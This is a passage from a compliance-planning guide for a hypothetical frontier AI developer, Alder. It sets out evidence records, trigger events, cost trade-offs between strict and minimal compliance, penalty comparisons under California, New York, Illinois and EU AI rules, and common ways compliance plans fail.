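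The owners should all work from one evidence file. Each entry records a fact, its date, who confirmed it and where the proof is. Suppose entry 212 records that an outside firm tested a model for two weeks in February, with links to the contract and the results. Alder's transparency report, its EU Model Report and its board papers would all rely on entry 212. If a test in June contradicts the February result, the compliance lawyer can look up all the documents that cite the entry and correct them together.

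Nelson Mullins similarly recommends keeping a record that links public statements to internal documents, and an incident log that notes when each incident was discovered. But organized records would also help an investigator who subpoenas them. Alder should store legal advice separately, so it is more likely to stay confidential, but should still include bad results in the records.

### Events that reopen the plan

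| Event | What the owner checks |
|---|---|
| Alder plans a training run above 10^25 or 10^26 operations | EU notification; coverage under the state laws |
| An investor reaches 5 percent, or Alder sells shares to the public | Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois |
| The president signs a federal AI statute | Which state duties it displaces, and from what date |
| New York's office proposes a rule | The level of detail in the framework; incident forms |
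| California's legislature takes up new thresholds, reporting rules or shutdown powers | The list of covered models; the cost estimates below |
| A court or a settlement halts enforcement of a state law | Whether the order protects Alder, and which duties remain |
| The AI Office issues guidance, or the EU revises its Code | The EU annex to the framework |
| A state designates a federal document for incident reporting | Whether following it would save any work |

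When the plan is reopened, the owner could have ten working days to recommend a change, and work would continue under the existing plan until the company approved one. Alder should also review the whole plan every quarter, since a small event, such as an investor buying a few more shares, is easy to miss.

### Building to the strictest version or doing the minimum

For work that could change, Alder can build to the strictest rules it expects, or do the minimum now and risk having to redo it. Let *S* be the cost of the strict build, *M* the cost of the minimum, *R* the cost of later rework, and *p* the probability of needing that rework.

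The strict build costs *S*. The minimum costs *M* if the rules stay as they are and *M* + *R* if they tighten. If *p* is the probability that they tighten, the minimum's expected cost is *M* + *pR*, so the strict build is cheaper on average when *S* − *M* is less than *pR*.

All the figures in this example are invented. If *S* is $6 million, *M* is $4 million and *R* is $5 million, the strict build costs an extra $2 million. Dividing that by the $5 million of possible rework gives 0.4, so Alder should build strictly if it thinks the chance of rework is above 40 percent.

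It can estimate that chance from the four futures:

| Future | Chance of the future | Chance of rework if it happens | Contribution to *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| States continue alone | 50% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Federal floor | 30% | 80% | 0.24 |
| Federal ceiling | 10% | 80% | 0.08 |
| Temporary freeze | 10% | 30% | 0.03 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.55 |

When *p* is 0.55, the minimum has an expected cost of $6.75 million, so the strict build saves $750,000 on average. But if Alder became sure that New York and California would leave their rules alone in the first future, *p* would fall to 0.35 and the minimum would be cheaper. A proposed New York rule is therefore a good reason to redo the calculation.

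The right choice for the whole programme can be wrong for some of its parts. Suppose that a strict system for keeping the records an auditor would need, such as approvals and access logs, costs $500,000, a basic one costs $300,000, and rebuilding the basic one costs another $800,000. The strict system then has the lower expected cost if the chance of rework is above 25 percent. Illinois has already enacted its audit requirement, and the federal proposals most likely to displace it also include audits, so Alder might put that chance at 90 percent, in which case it should build the strict system.

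Software that files incident reports automatically gives the opposite result. Suppose it costs $900,000, while training staff to fill in the forms costs $200,000 and switching to software later would cost another $1 million. The threshold is then 0.7, meaning that buying the software now has the lower expected cost only if Alder is more than 70% likely to need it. Alder would need it only if reportable incidents became common, so it should train its staff and wait.

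### What is known about real costs

There is little public data on what frontier developers spend to comply, and the closest evidence comes from other rules. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for high-risk AI. That was a forecast for a different kind of product, and it did not include the cost of testing whether a model could help with biological weapons.

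In 2025, the US Government Accountability Office reported, using company filings, that companies' audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost their exemption from an outside audit of their internal financial controls. Illinois's auditors must also assess internal controls, but they will need scarcer expertise and have no established method, so their early audits could cost much more.

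Alder must also pay part of what New York and Illinois spend administering their laws. New York's text doesn't specify whether a developer's share depends on its revenue, its number of models or something else. Illinois's text lets the agency add any shortfall from earlier years, so a low charge in the first year may lead to a higher one in the second.

Testing the models is the largest expense, but much of it would exist without the state laws. The leading developers tested for dangerous capabilities before any law required them to. When Alder estimates *S* and *M*, it should count only the work it would not otherwise do, or it will overstate both.

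### What the formula leaves out

Under the formula, a strict build is safe, but every strict promise Alder publishes adds to its legal exposure. Alder can reduce this risk by doing more than it promises. For example, it could test every model weekly but commit only to monthly testing, as long as it describes its practice accurately.

Delaying a release can cost more than the rework itself. Alder's $2 billion in annual revenue is about $38 million a week. If a new model would add a tenth to that, holding it back for two weeks while staff rewrite a required report would lose Alder about $7.7 million in sales, which is more than all of *R* in the example. But building to a strict standard now also takes time, and the engineers doing it cannot work on something else.

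The formula also omits the value of safety itself. Suppose stricter controls cut the yearly chance of a theft that would cost Alder $100 million from 5 percent to 3 percent. They would save an average of $2 million a year, enough to cover the entire extra cost of the strict build even if every state repealed its law. Filling in a third copy of a form has no such benefit, so when two tasks have similar thresholds, Alder should spend on the one that makes an accident less likely.

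Finally, even a strict build may need rework if Congress imposes a requirement that Alder did not foresee, such as a different kind of audit. In the example, the strict build saves $750,000, so it stops being worthwhile if Alder expects its rework to cost more than that.

### Comparing the penalties

For a firm with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalties are:

| | Maximum | Amount for this firm | Time to earn it |
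|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| New York | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million, then $3 million | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes |
| Illinois | Same as New York | $1 million, then $3 million | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes |
| EU | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $600 million | 11 days |

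Ten violations in each state would cost the firm up to $10 million in California and $28 million each in New York and Illinois. The total of $66 million is about a ninth of the EU's maximum fine. None of the state laws explains how to count violations, so a developer that ignored its framework for a month could have committed one violation or many.

New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 for each day that a disclosure statement is missing or false. Thirty days would add only $30,000 to the main penalty for failing to submit a required document. Both states publish a list of the developers that have filed, so customers and journalists could notice a missing name.

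Gluck's chart lists court orders to stop a violation among New York's remedies, but the penalty section of the amended act provides only for monetary penalties. The attorney general may still be able to seek such an order under the state's general law against repeated illegal conduct in business. Enforcement will also have dedicated staff, as EconoTimes reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI unit on November 17.

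State penalties alone rarely justify a strict build. If it cut Alder's chance of a $1 million penalty from 20 percent to 5 percent in each state, the expected saving would be $450,000, far below the extra $2 million cost. Alder's maximum fine in the EU is $60 million, so reducing the chance of the full fine by only five percentage points would save an expected $3 million. On these invented figures, the EU fine justifies the strict build, which also benefits the states.

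### How plans fail

Some developers may stop work because they expect Congress to override state laws. A developer that did so in May 2025, when the House passed its moratorium, would have had only three months to write a framework after Newsom signed SB 53. The moratorium failed, as did later attempts at preemption. The first sign that a developer has stopped too early is a project plan with tasks marked "on hold" even though their legal deadlines have not moved. Cancelled hiring and a missed registration come later.

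Treating EU compliance as enough is an easier mistake, because the EU's documents are longer and more demanding. Freshfields' *Compliance in a Global AI Market* warns that California's incident-reporting requirements "mirror, but do not replicate" the EU's. The comparison is with the EU's rules for high-risk systems, but the warning applies equally to frontier models. Alder could send the AI Office an excellent framework and still break California law by not publishing one. Signs of this mistake include a procedure that never mentions a state agency and a list of models that omits those the company uses only internally.

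Inconsistencies between documents develop more slowly. For example, a safety team might change a threshold, and staff might update the EU annex but not the public framework. Staff can catch this by choosing ten statements from published documents each quarter and tracing each to the evidence file. The documents have already started to diverge if two of them give different figures for the same threshold, or if nobody can tell which version was in force when a model was released.

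A plan can also repeat mistakes from the summaries it relies on. KPMG's comparison of the three laws, updated in August 2026, still describes New York's amendments as moving through a vote, although Hochul signed them in March. Nelson Mullins's guide suggests that SB 53 does not explicitly require an annual review of the framework, but section 22757.12(b)(1) does. A developer that trusted the guide could miss the first date on the calendar. Each owner should check the deadline against the statute and write the section number beside it.
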